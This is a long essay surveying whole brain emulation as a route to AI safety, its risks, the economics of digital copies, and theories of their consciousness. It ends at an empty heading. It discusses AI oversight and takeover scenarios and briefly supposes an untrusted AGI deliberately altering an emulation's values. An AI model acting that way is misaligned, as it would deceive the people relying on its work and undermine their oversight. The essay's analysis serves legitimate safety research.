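A slowdown after AGI might give researchers time to build a human emulation. Supporters think this would be worth doing because the emulation would start with human values. Developers shape an AI system's goals through training, but nobody can reliably check which goals result. A faithful copy of a person would care about the same things as the original, even if nobody could write them down. People who had known the original for decades could also say whether she was trustworthy.

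A laboratory could scan someone trustworthy and run several copies of her to work on alignment or check the output of AI systems. The Foresight Institute's report on its 2023 workshop suggests that emulations could help people oversee AI and improve the human feedback that developers use to train it. A more ambitious plan would raise a copy to superintelligence in small steps. Operators might enlarge the copy's memory slightly, compare the copy with an unaltered one, and continue only if its character seemed the same.

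A second workshop, in Berkeley, compared several ways of using brain research to make AI safer. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, lists "solves alignment" among the benefits of high-fidelity emulation, which copies the brain's biology in detail. Participants guessed that low-fidelity emulation, which trains a machine learning model on recordings of a person's brain activity and behaviour, would cost $1 billion to $2 billion for a human, about half as much as high-fidelity emulation. But they doubted that such a model would behave well in situations its data didn't cover, and one working group considered high-fidelity emulation safer. The argument that an emulation would inherit a person's values is weak for a low-fidelity copy, which might imitate the person's kindness without having the motives behind it.

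Even a perfect copy would have only the values of the person scanned, and many people are cruel or easily corrupted. Copies of one person would also share the same blind spots, so a laboratory that wanted independent judgements would have to scan several people, and the scan would kill each of them.

### A copy that is slightly wrong

The first human emulation will probably contain errors, because the brain's learning rules are still largely unknown. djbinder warns in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* that the result could be someone "effectively drunk or insane". Small genetic differences can alter how people think, much as drugs do. Changing a single amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that helps break down dopamine, has a measurable effect. Errors in a simulation could be much larger and could put the simulated brain into states that no living brain can enter.

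A supporter could reply that changing a person doesn't necessarily make them dangerous. Millions of people take antidepressants and keep their consciences, and people don't generally distrust a colleague because of her variant of the COMT gene. This is a good reply for errors within the normal human range, but not for errors outside it.

Benson-Tilsen's essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* responds partly to Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 report. He thinks decent behaviour depends on many features of the brain, and that a copy missing one of them might not be safe to run. He admits that his examples are fanciful, but real cases support him. People with psychopathy can reason well while caring very little about others. An emulation could likewise pass every test of intelligence but lack something that made the original person trustworthy.

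### Power, speed and self-modification

A faithful copy would also live in conditions no human has experienced. It might be able to duplicate itself, think faster than everyone around it and edit its own brain. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports on a workshop where Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote emulation, raised the possibility that a single uploaded "bad actor" could dominate everyone else. Jaan Tallinn, who has helped found AI safety organisations, worried about highly capable emulations that aren't quite human. If giving up some of their humanity made emulations more effective, those that did so could gain an advantage over the rest.

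Competition could change a population of emulations even if no individual changed. Rao reports that Maria Avramidou of Oxford University applied evolutionary theory to this problem at the Berkeley workshop. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of emulations are keen to copy themselves and double in number every year, while the others double every two years. After 12 years, the keen copiers would make up 39 per cent of the population. The population's values would have drifted towards those of people who like making copies of themselves, even if every copy were faithful to its original.

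Avramidou proposes shaping the environment so that competition rewards better behaviour. Governments could limit copying, for example, and the first emulations would be easy to control because they would need so much hardware. By djbinder's estimates, 1 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 20 emulations, at no more than about five times human speed. A lone emulation would therefore have trouble taking over the world in secret. Benson-Tilsen considers self-modification risky but thinks a successful emulation would be worth the risk, because he expects AGI to kill everyone otherwise.

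Limits on copying and self-modification would still let emulations do research or supervise AI, but would rule out raising one to superintelligence. Inherited values also offer the least protection under that plan. If a small chemical change can alter someone's personality, the much larger changes needed for superintelligence could alter it far more. djbinder suspects that the effects would be harder to interpret than those of a change to an AI system, whose developers chose its architecture. The unaltered copy in the plan could help for the first few steps, but eventually it would be judging a mind it couldn't understand, as humans would be with superintelligent AI.

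### Inspecting a copied brain

djbinder also doubts that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI in the first place. Researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and by the time emulations exist, they will have spent far more effort on designing and testing AI.

But an emulation would be much easier to inspect than a living brain. Patrick Mineault, a researcher at the AI institute Mila, told the Berkeley workshop that scientists could observe every part of a virtual brain, repeat an experiment exactly, and remove a component to see what it did. In principle, they would have as much access to an emulation as to a language model.

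Being able to inspect a system doesn't mean understanding it, though. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay pointed out that people can already read every activation in an AI system without learning how its intelligence works. Researchers have at least practised on language models for years, while nobody has had a human emulation to study. Testing an emulation would also be harder to justify. Developers can put a language model through thousands of simulated temptations and threats, but doing that to a copied person might be torture.

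One advantage of emulations is that testers could compare them with a known person and draw on what psychologists have learned about people, whereas an AI system has no original. This would help testers find out whether a copy was faithful, but they still wouldn't know how even a faithful copy would behave once it had power.

djbinder adds that people may not need emulations for these jobs. Living humans with AI tools could supervise AI for a tiny fraction of the $40,000 an hour that an emulation might cost. Anyone who wants to study human values can interview living people, or use language models, which have learned a great deal about values from human writing. The best remaining case for emulations is work that requires a particular person's judgement at several times human speed, and that may be a small category.

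### What partial emulations could do for AI

Benson-Tilsen accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but his main objection is that research towards one is harmful until it almost completely succeeds. He thinks solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would be "quite bad", and that any project that makes real progress is most likely to end up in that range.

He starts from the fact that brain research advances unevenly. Some parts of the brain are easier to reach, some processes are faster or simpler to model, and mouse brains are easier than human ones. Researchers will therefore be able to reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent before they can reproduce a person. AI developers could take those partial emulations, or just the methods for making them, and train them further without needing to keep the result human.

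One commenter on the essay argued that a careful project would begin with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse wouldn't take over the world. Benson-Tilsen answered that someone else could take the simulated mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it. He named Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, as a likely customer for such results. One of its neuroscientists has said the company wants to collect data that will help it discover the brain's "core algorithm".

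A second problem is that a project that can't measure how neurons change over hours might use machine learning to fill the gap, rewarding whatever makes the whole emulation work. A learning rule that works is easier to find than the one humans have, so the emulation could behave like the original for 30 seconds but become steadily less human as it learned. Each gap filled this way would make the system more capable but weaken the reason for trusting it. The project would also show AI developers how to turn brain data into a better AI.

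Researchers could try to avoid these problems by copying the brain without understanding it, or by leaving out the slow processes behind learning. Benson-Tilsen doubts that pure copying would work, since most proposals for making emulation affordable involve simplifying the brain, which requires understanding it. Leaving out learning would be safer, but he thinks an emulated person who functioned for only a minute would be about as useful as a modern language model. He also thinks such a large project would be very hard to keep secret.

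Koene and Anders Sandberg were more hopeful at the workshop Wiley describes. They thought emulation could depend mainly on reproducing low-level processes in neurons, which might teach AI developers little about how intelligence works. This is possible, but it is the copying strategy that Benson-Tilsen considers unworkable. The simulations built so far partly support his view, because their builders had to decide which details of the neurons to leave out.

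### Why mapping may be safer than emulation

Some brain research could help alignment more than it helps AI development. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) distinguishes the cortex and several other regions, which run large learning algorithms, from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain innate drives, such as hunger and probably the roots of compassion. He wants scientists to understand the drives first, so that anyone who later builds a brain-like AI will know how to make it care about people.

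Byrnes thinks a connectome would help scientists understand the innate drives much more than the learning algorithms. The wiring of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned, much as a trained AI system's parameters do, and reveals little about how it learned. The drives come from specialised circuits, whose wiring is more informative. In his exchange with Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes estimates that the regions containing these circuits have a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that scientists carefully describe about ten a year. At that rate, describing them all would take centuries. A connectome could show scientists which groups to study first.

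Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They suggest that knowing how the brain produces social motives might help developers design better rewards for AI systems. Training with human feedback changes how a system behaves, but they worry that it does much less to shape the system's internal drives. They note that the cubic-millimetre maps of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

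Benson-Tilsen partly accepts this argument for mapping, but he worries that a published connectome would make partial emulations easier to build. He also distrusts accepting slightly faster AI in exchange for progress on alignment, because people have argued for this before and the results were bad. Byrnes replies that such trades need strict scrutiny but that some are worth making. He thinks he is unlikely to be able to delay AGI indefinitely, so he believes someone has to work on alignment, even if that brings AGI slightly sooner.

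Byrnes has the better argument about brain mapping, but that argument doesn't justify a full emulation project. Brain maps are fairly safe because they reveal little about how the brain learns, and an emulation can't work without that knowledge. Byrnes himself agrees with Benson-Tilsen's main point about projects that aim at true human emulation.

### Is the spillover only a day?

djbinder's memo puts a number on the risk. An appendix, written mostly by Claude, estimates how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the size of this investment relative to a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

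0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The 3 per cent figure is a judgement. Neuroscience may account for as much as a fifth of the major advances in the whole history of deep learning, but for about 5 per cent of those in the past 15 years and almost none in the past five. The 7 per cent figure is based on an assumption that the world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on neuroscience relevant to computation. With lower and higher values for both figures, the result ranges from 0.2 to 4 days.

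An average of about a day could hide a small chance of a much larger effect. The memo also considers a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience makes a discovery that brings advanced AI forward by five years. If the field spends $15 billion in a decade, $100 million pays for 1/150 of the work and has about one chance in 750 of being responsible for the discovery. On average, that would bring advanced AI forward by 2.4 days.

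The estimate is reasonable for a modest grant today, but it doesn't really answer Benson-Tilsen, because it treats emulation research as typical neuroscience and he claims that a project close to success would be far from typical. Such a project would also be much larger. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion programme would bring AI forward by about 80 days, even without a breakthrough.

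The commenter who proposed starting with flies and mice also thought the spillover hardly mattered, because AI companies are making rapid progress anyway. Benson-Tilsen replied that the case for emulation depends on human brains being able to do something important that AI still can't. A successful project would have to put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could use it. If AI can already do everything a brain can, the spillover is harmless, but emulations are also much less useful.

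Emulations could probably arrive before superintelligence only if AI development were paused, but a pause would also make this problem worse, because leaked ideas would matter most when other AI research had slowed. A government that banned work on more capable AI while paying for emulation research would be funding one of the few legal ways to discover new learning algorithms.

### Emulation first or AI first

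In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom saw several possible advantages in emulation arriving before AI. People understand human abilities better than those of a new kind of AI, emulations might inherit human motives, and the transition might be slower. But he was cautious about each advantage. For instance, people could know what a copied person can do without knowing how she will respond to enhancement.

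He also pointed out that emulation wouldn't remove the need for a safe transition to AI. Emulations would eventually build AI more capable than themselves, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, likewise say that emulation is not a "stable resting point", though it may help people build safe AI. One reason to expect the second transition came from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher at Koene's workshop, who thought emulation was a terrible way to develop a self-improving mind and that engineered AI would do it better.

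If e is the risk of catastrophe in the transition to emulations, and a is the risk in the later transition to AI, the total risk is

1 − (1 − e)(1 − a)

Suppose going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk and the transition to emulations a 10 per cent risk. Developing emulations first is then safer only if it reduces the later AI risk below about 22 per cent. Bostrom thought it might well reduce that risk, since fast and perhaps wiser digital minds could do more work on the problem beforehand. But he found it very unclear whether the total risk would be lower. In his view, the emulation route looks attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about how biological humans would handle AI.

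Bostrom worried that emulation research would lead first to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person, and that this might be more dangerous than AI designed from scratch. In an example with invented numbers, achieving emulation first reduces the later AI risk to 10 per cent, for a total of 19 per cent, while neuromorphic AI carries a 40 per cent risk. If an emulation project were equally likely to produce either, the average risk would be 29.5 per cent, barely below the original 30. A likely chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead could therefore easily cancel the benefit of pursuing emulation.

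Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would very likely come before emulation, because anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build such an AI. If laboratories had complete human connectomes ready by then, emulation might follow soon after. With a good deal of luck, a very secret project might even have a few years with emulations but without brain-like AI.

Since Bostrom wrote, AI has come to do a growing share of scientific work, and the fastest route to emulation now depends on AGI's help. The realistic version of his plan is to stop at AGI, use it to build emulations, and have the emulations prepare for superintelligence. But if people don't trust the AGI, they have little reason to trust a brain model whose learning rules it worked out, because errors or deliberate changes could alter the copy's values. They would have to check the AGI's work before they had any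 emulations to help them.

Emulations would need secure computers as well. Someone who stole a copy of a trusted person could run it in private and alter it until it obeyed. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that open research would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but might make it more dangerous otherwise. They tentatively favour openness, which would make it harder for one group to monopolise the technology but would also give AI developers every partial result.

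## Work, wages and population in a society of digital people

An emulation would need someone to pay for its computer. Emulations that had to earn the money would compete for work under conditions no human worker has faced. Training a human surgeon takes more than a decade and produces one surgeon, but a hospital that trained an emulated surgeon could make a thousand equally skilled copies as soon as it had the computers to run them. It could speed them up in an emergency and pause them when no patients were waiting. It could also save the surgeon's state when she was rested and alert, and begin every operation with a copy in that state.

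### What a copy would earn

Suppose an hour of an emulation's work sells for w and the computer costs c. Anyone who runs one more copy makes an hourly profit of w − c. While that is above zero, people will keep adding copies. The extra copies compete for the same work and push w down, and the copying stops when

w = c

Malthus argued that population grows until wages barely keep people alive. Applied to digital people, his argument implies that they would be copied until wages barely pay for the computers they run on. This assumes that the law allows unlimited copying, that enough people agree to it, and that employers don't care which copy they hire.

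Hanson gives a fuller version in Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*:

w = c + T/n + m

Here T is the cost of training a worker divided by the hours one copy works, and n is the number of copies that share the training. The last term, m, is the extra pay needed to get a second good worker to compete for that type of job. If training costs $2 million and 1,000 copies each work 2,000 hours, it adds only $1 to the hourly wage.

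Humans in the same job would face the same limit, since few employers would pay a human more than an equally good copy costs. But at the $40,000 an hour estimated in "Running a scanned brain as software", copies would threaten almost nobody's job. To match a human who earns $200 an hour, the cost would have to fall 200-fold, which means halving about 7.6 times (log₂ 200). If the same chips could run the emulation at five times human speed, the work a human does in an hour would cost $8,000, and the cost would have to halve about 5.3 times.

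| Human hourly wage | Halvings needed at human speed | Halvings needed at five times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| $50 | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| $10 | 12.0 | 9.6 |

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, show that the price of microprocessors, adjusted for quality, fell by 48 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. The wait for 7.6 halvings would be about 8 years at the faster rate and more than 60 at the slower one. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer than ordinary processors, and better emulation software would also shorten the wait.

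The world would also need far more chips. The figures in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* imply that all of today's chips could run only about 2,000 emulations.

### Hanson's economy of copies

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what society would look like once emulations were cheap. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and brains so poorly understood that nobody can improve them beyond small tweaks. He also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, which leaves plenty of work for emulations.

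Once about 1,000 people have been scanned and are competing for jobs, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware. Most of the pay would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Their members would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires and Olympic champions, and would perhaps work 12 hours a day. Short-lived copies would do most of the work. Employers would start them in the morning and end or retire them at the end of the day, making the work two or three times cheaper. Someone who works 12 hours in every 24 needs two hours of computer time for each hour of work, while a short-lived copy doesn't use computer time for the hours off.

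Emulations would be poor in Hanson's world, but they wouldn't go hungry or fall ill, and they could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual places. He thinks most of them would be glad to be alive.

*Brain emulation economies* (2015) explains why Hanson also expects extremely fast growth. Today a shortage of workers limits what extra machines can add. In a standard model where labour earns 60 per cent of income, doubling the machines alone raises output by about 32 per cent (a factor of 2⁰·⁴). If factories could make workers too, the economy could double both, which would double output. Hanson thinks the economy might then double every month, or even faster.

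He supports this with a historical pattern. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial age. Another speed-up of similar size would bring the doubling time to between 22 and 82 days. But two past transitions are weak evidence for a third. The argument about factories is better, though it depends on how quickly people can build chip factories, and building one now takes years. Thompson and colleagues add that shortages of materials such as rare earths could limit growth.

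Humans in this world would lose their jobs, but those with investments would live well. If $1,000 grew as fast as an economy that doubled every month, it would be worth about $4 million after a year. People with nothing to invest would not benefit from this growth. Investors would depend on emulations continuing to respect human property, which Hanson thinks likely because people today rarely rob or kill the retired.

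Writing on Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan doubted most of the detail in Hanson's predictions. Hanson often reasons that emulations will behave as humans do, but he also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan thinks employers would pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain. This is a strong objection to Hanson's predictions about family life, religion and politics, which depend on who gets copied, but a much weaker one to his prediction about wages.

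### Experiments on oneself, and rulers who never leave

Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* focuses less on wages. His digital people have rights and are much like present humans, but they could become more productive by experimenting on themselves. Someone learning a skill might make hundreds of copies of themselves, have each try a different method, and make more copies of the most successful one.

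Copying digital people could transform social science. To find out whether meditation helps, researchers now have to compare groups of people who differ in many other ways. A digital person could have one copy meditate for several years at high speed and compare it with a copy that didn't. Researchers could also pay New Yorkers to send copies of themselves to live in Chicago. These experiments would be far more informative than today's, but someone who controlled the computers could also experiment on copies who refused.

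Many copies would have short lives or retire early, so it matters whether they would accept this. Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes a copy who wakes up and learns that he exists to write half of a report. He can do the work and then go to sleep for good, while the original lives on. He can retire to a virtual community that runs very slowly and therefore cheaply. Or he can stay at full speed, like an identical twin, but then neither of them may make a temporary copy again. Slow retirement might not be cheap at first, because early emulations need most of their chips to hold the brain's connections, however slowly they run. To lower the cost, operators would have to keep retired copies on cheaper storage and load them only occasionally.

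Karnofsky's greatest concern is lock-in, a state in which some values or rulers become very hard to change. This danger doesn't depend on whether emulations work for wages. A digital dictator would not have to age, and could program the virtual world to return to an earlier state whenever someone was about to remove him. Outsiders could still attack the computers running that world, unless they were light-years away. A good society could use the same methods to protect basic rights.

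### Copies that act as one

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members would let themselves be deleted for the group's sake. Copies who cared mainly about their own survival would refuse deletion, but a superorganism could run each short task on a copy saved at its most alert and delete that copy afterwards. It could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest.

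When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a superorganism with a small productivity advantage can take over. Suppose ordinary copies produce $10 of value an hour and pay $10 for their computers. A superorganism whose copies produce $11 can offer $10.50 for the same computers, and the ordinary copies can no longer afford to run. Only a few people need to be willing to sacrifice themselves at first, because they can be copied. Shulman thinks a soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could continue her life's projects.

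Superorganisms would also be unusually good at keeping their values stable. A government could fill its police force with copies of one loyal officer and replace each with a fresh copy before her views had time to change. This might protect a democratic constitution or make a tyranny permanent. Rival states could also enforce a treaty through joint teams of inspectors, regularly resetting the inspectors' memories so that neither side learned the other's secrets. But such states might be more willing to fight, because a superorganism could replace its members even if a war killed 90 per cent of them.

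Bostrom described an even bleaker result of competition in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). As Shulman summarises it, unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future. In the example above, copies who spent a tenth of their working time on music or friends would produce $9 an hour and be unable to pay a $10 rent. Bostrom's argument assumes that such pleasures don't pay for themselves and that someone can produce workers without them. (Whether any digital worker would feel anything is a separate question, which "Whether a digital copy is conscious, and whether it is the same person" takes up.)

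Hanson replies that productive people tend to be happier, so competition might favour contented workers. That may hold for copies of ordinary humans, but competitors who can alter the brain might find a way to keep the productivity without the happiness. Shulman thinks competition would push them to try even changes that risked insanity. He recommends choosing the first emulations for their benevolence and testing them carefully, in the hope that they would agree on global rules before competition changed them.

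### Limits, taxes and shared ownership

Governments could prevent wages from falling to the cost of hardware. Suppose running a copy costs $10 an hour, and a legal limit on copying holds the wage at $50. Each copy then has $40 an hour left after paying her running costs, unless the owner of the licence to copy her takes it. A tax of $40 an hour on each copy would also raise the wage to $50, but the government would collect the $40 to share out, leaving the copy $10 to cover her running costs. Shared ownership of the computers would instead leave the wage at $10 and give everyone part of the rental income.

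Any of these could work in a single country, but competition from other countries makes them difficult. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year and soon be far larger than that of a neighbour that had chosen to grow slowly. Hanson therefore thinks that limits on copying would need strong global coordination and a great deal of surveillance. This objection depends on his growth forecast. If the economy doubled every five years, governments would have much longer to agree on rules. "Laws and institutions for enhanced and digital people" describes some of these rules.

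### When AI does the same work for less

All these accounts assume that employers want emulations, which now looks doubtful. djbinder's memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, concludes that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI for mental work. It estimates that emulations would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as humans for the same amount of thinking, and that AI would cost far less than either.

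Cheaper chips wouldn't solve this, because AI runs on chips too. Suppose an AI system that does the same job needs ten chips at $2 an hour each, or $20 an hour. An emulation that needs 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour, 2,000 times as much. After the price of chips halves 7.6 times, the emulation costs about $200 an hour, the same as the human, but the AI costs about 10 cents. Only a much more efficient way of running emulations could close that gap.

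Hanson also assumed that brain emulation would arrive before human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. AI agents already complete many research tasks that would take a person several hours, while nobody has emulated even a fly. His book is now more useful as a guide to an economy of copied AI workers, which also need training only once and cost only their hardware to run. Similarly, Caplan argued in 2016 that Hanson greatly overstated the difference between emulations and AI. Hanson's predictions about clans and retired copies would not apply to AI workers, because they depend on workers with human lives and motives.

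A society with cheap AI could still contain a vast number of digital people. People might become digital to escape illness, live longer or settle other star systems. Most would live on savings, public support or a share of the computers rather than wages, and the size of the digital population would depend on who was willing to pay for its existence. A few might still earn a living where customers wanted a particular person, such as a favourite novelist.

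### Human wages after AGI

Unlike emulations, biological humans don't use computing power just by being alive. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) explains why this advantage could keep their wages above zero. He assumes that computers can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work that growth requires, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because it pays too little to be worth automating.

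When every kind of work is a bottleneck, total output in his model becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computing power, H is the amount that would be needed to replace all human work, and A is the output from each unit. A worker therefore earns A times the computing power that she saves. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). If H stays at 100 while Q grows from 100 to 9,900, that share falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, although wages stay the same.

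Restrepo also shows that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could produce more by setting up a zone without AI and working as people did before. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, the people in the zone might not be able to afford them. Even when the argument holds, it applies only to total wages, and some workers could lose heavily.

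Wages fare worse in other models. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages first rise as computers make people more productive, but can eventually fall as fast as the price of computers. Restrepo's model differs largely because that price levels off, since each extra unit of computing power can always produce something of value. In Korinek and Suh's *AGI Scenarios*, wages drop sharply beyond a threshold, even though some tasks still need people. Restrepo's model also allows for sudden drops, when AI learns to do the last task that made a skill scarce.

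Thompson and colleagues are much less certain than Restrepo that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares a world without AI with one where AI can do everything, but today's workers start somewhere in between and might already have received most of the gains. Thompson and colleagues also think some work would keep its value because a human does it. For instance, few people would pay to watch machines play football.

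Augmentation could raise a person's wage in Restrepo's model, but it would barely change labour's share of income. If enhancement made someone ten times as hard to replace, she would earn ten times as much. djbinder's memo uses a forecast in which the world's stock of AI computing power grows from the equivalent of 18 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 to 100 million two years later. At that rate, computing power grows tenfold in less than three years. Even if everyone became ten times as hard to replace, labour's share would return to its starting level in that time, before children enhanced at birth were old enough to work.

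### Being paid and keeping a say

People could be richer than ever and still have little influence. Suppose the economy produces $100 today and people earn $60 of it. If it later produces $10,000 and they receive $200 in wages and benefits, they have more than three times as much to spend, but they direct only 2 per cent of the economy, down from 60 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until people struggle to buy necessities.

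Their explanation is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments have historically needed taxpayers, educated workers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him, a check that automated police would remove. On the economic side, Restrepo notes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI "we would not be missed".

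Sharing out the income from AI therefore solves only part of the problem. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when citizens live on payments from the state, the state gains economic power over them. They compare this with countries whose governments live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies might gain enough political influence to change how income is shared.

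Norway is a partial counterexample, because it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. Its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil, which is a good reason to settle people's rights and their share of AI wealth before AGI arrives. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, so it doesn't show that democracy would last in a country that didn't need them at all. Pensioners also keep their votes after they stop working, but workers who expect to retire one day have a reason to protect pensioners' rights.

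Enhanced humans might understand institutions run by AI better, and so be harder to mislead. That could help them use whatever influence they had, but it wouldn't make the state need them. If the state did need a few thousand of them to supervise AI, those supervisors would gain bargaining power, but everyone else might not.

Digital people would be in a weaker bargaining position than human workers, unless they controlled the computers they ran on. Human workers can strike even when they are poor. If digital people went on strike, their employer could delete them and restore copies saved before the dispute began.

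## Whether a digital copy is conscious, and whether it is the same person

Deleting an emulation harms it only if it has a life of its own to lose, and many people would say this requires consciousness. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called an organism conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. It probably feels like something to be a bat but not to be a stone. If digital people were not conscious, a galaxy full of them would contain no happiness or suffering, and replacing humanity with them would be a disaster.

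If unconscious copies of humans populated the far future, the disaster would be hard to notice. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky points out that such copies would still work, settle space and believe themselves to be conscious. They could also solve alignment or check an AI system's work, so whether they are conscious matters much less for those jobs than for the plan to populate the far future. Wrongly deciding that emulations feel nothing would also be terrible, because people might then run billions of them in misery.

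### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that a copy would be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he imagines tiny devices replacing a person's neurons one by one, each responding to its inputs exactly as the old neuron would have. The person therefore behaves as she always has, and still says she is conscious when her whole brain is electronic.

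Her experience might have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed the same. To rule out a sudden loss, Chalmers looks at the replacement that supposedly caused it. Engineers could divide that replacement into ten smaller ones, and divide those again. Either the loss turns out to be gradual, or replacing a tiny part of one neuron eliminates all her experience, which is very hard to believe. If her experience faded gradually, then halfway through she might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone who reasons normally could be so wrong about her own experience, so he concludes that it would stay the same.

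If so, consciousness depends only on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of. Some properties, such as wetness, do depend on the material, so a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Chalmers thinks consciousness is more like computing, which a simulated computer really does.

Karnofsky adds a last step, in which someone takes the network of digital neurons out of the head and feeds it signals directly. He also argues separately that a digital copy of him would insist it was conscious, using the same reasoning and facts as he does, so he has no rational basis for trusting that reasoning only in himself. The insistence alone proves little, since a chatbot can learn it from human writing, so the argument works only if the copy reaches the belief by the same process. A critic can still reply that Karnofsky believes he is conscious because he has experiences, not because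 he reasoned his way to it, and that whether the copy has experiences too is the point in dispute.

### Where the replacement argument is weak

Chalmers assumes that an electronic part could match a neuron perfectly. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks this is a fantasy, as the essay *Digital people* explains. Neurons are living cells that respond to blood flow and to small molecules diffusing through the tissue, so a person with a half-electronic brain would behave differently, and might well feel different too. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes. Electronic neurons would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places. Some neurons also fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals, so their signalling is part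 of how they stay alive.

These facts count against the replacement argument more than against emulation. A simulation can include nitric oxide, blood flow and anything else that matters if it has more computing power, and Godfrey-Smith accepts that this is possible in principle. But *Digital people* notes that it is hard to see how a brain could gradually become such a simulation, and Chalmers's argument is about what happens during the gradual change. Real emulations wouldn't be made gradually either, because a laboratory would destroy the brain and start the software later. Chalmers's argument also covers only exact functional copies, and the first emulations would have faulty learning rules.

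Seth also reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If experience does depend on biology, it would fade during the replacement, and the person might not notice, because experience can change without the person being aware of the change. Block is right that Chalmers has shown only that the biological view has a strange consequence. Trying the procedure wouldn't settle the matter either, because the person would give the same answers whether or not she still felt anything.

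### Integrated information theory

Some theories imply that an emulation on an ordinary computer would feel nothing, however accurate it was. The most precise is neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. It starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as being unified, and works out what a physical system would need to have them. Each system gets a score, Φ (phi), for how strongly its parts affect one another as a single whole.

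The score, Φ, depends on the hardware, whatever program is running. A simulated neuron may seem to affect thousands of others, but the processor carries out those effects. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that Φ therefore stays low at every level of description. *Consciousness* (2014), a statement of the theory, concludes that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing".

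Even meeting Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation, which requires the same rule and a one-to-one match between states, wouldn't guarantee that a digital copy is conscious. Two devices might both count repeatedly from 0 to 7, yet have different scores because their internal wiring differs. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts, though, that an electronic brain would be conscious if its physical causes and effects were organised very much like a natural brain's. The same digital person might therefore be conscious on one kind of chip and not on another, without ever being able to tell.

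Tononi's integrated information theory is least convincing when it denies that an emulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Murray Shanahan argues against the theory by imagining neurons gradually replaced with digital substitutes, and says it has trouble explaining self-knowledge. If the theory is right, an emulation of Tononi would describe its inner life and write the same papers about it, yet be completely mistaken. It is then unclear how the real Tononi's papers could be a response to his experience, since a system without any experience would write the same ones.

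The experimental evidence doesn't settle the matter. Christof Koch, a prominent supporter of the theory, bet Chalmers a case of wine that scientists would identify the brain activity behind consciousness by June 2023. Tests comparing the theory with a leading rival gave partly conflicting results, as Koch described in Scientific American, and he handed over the wine. Even a clear victory would have been evidence about which parts of the human brain matter, but not much evidence about computers.

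### Biological views

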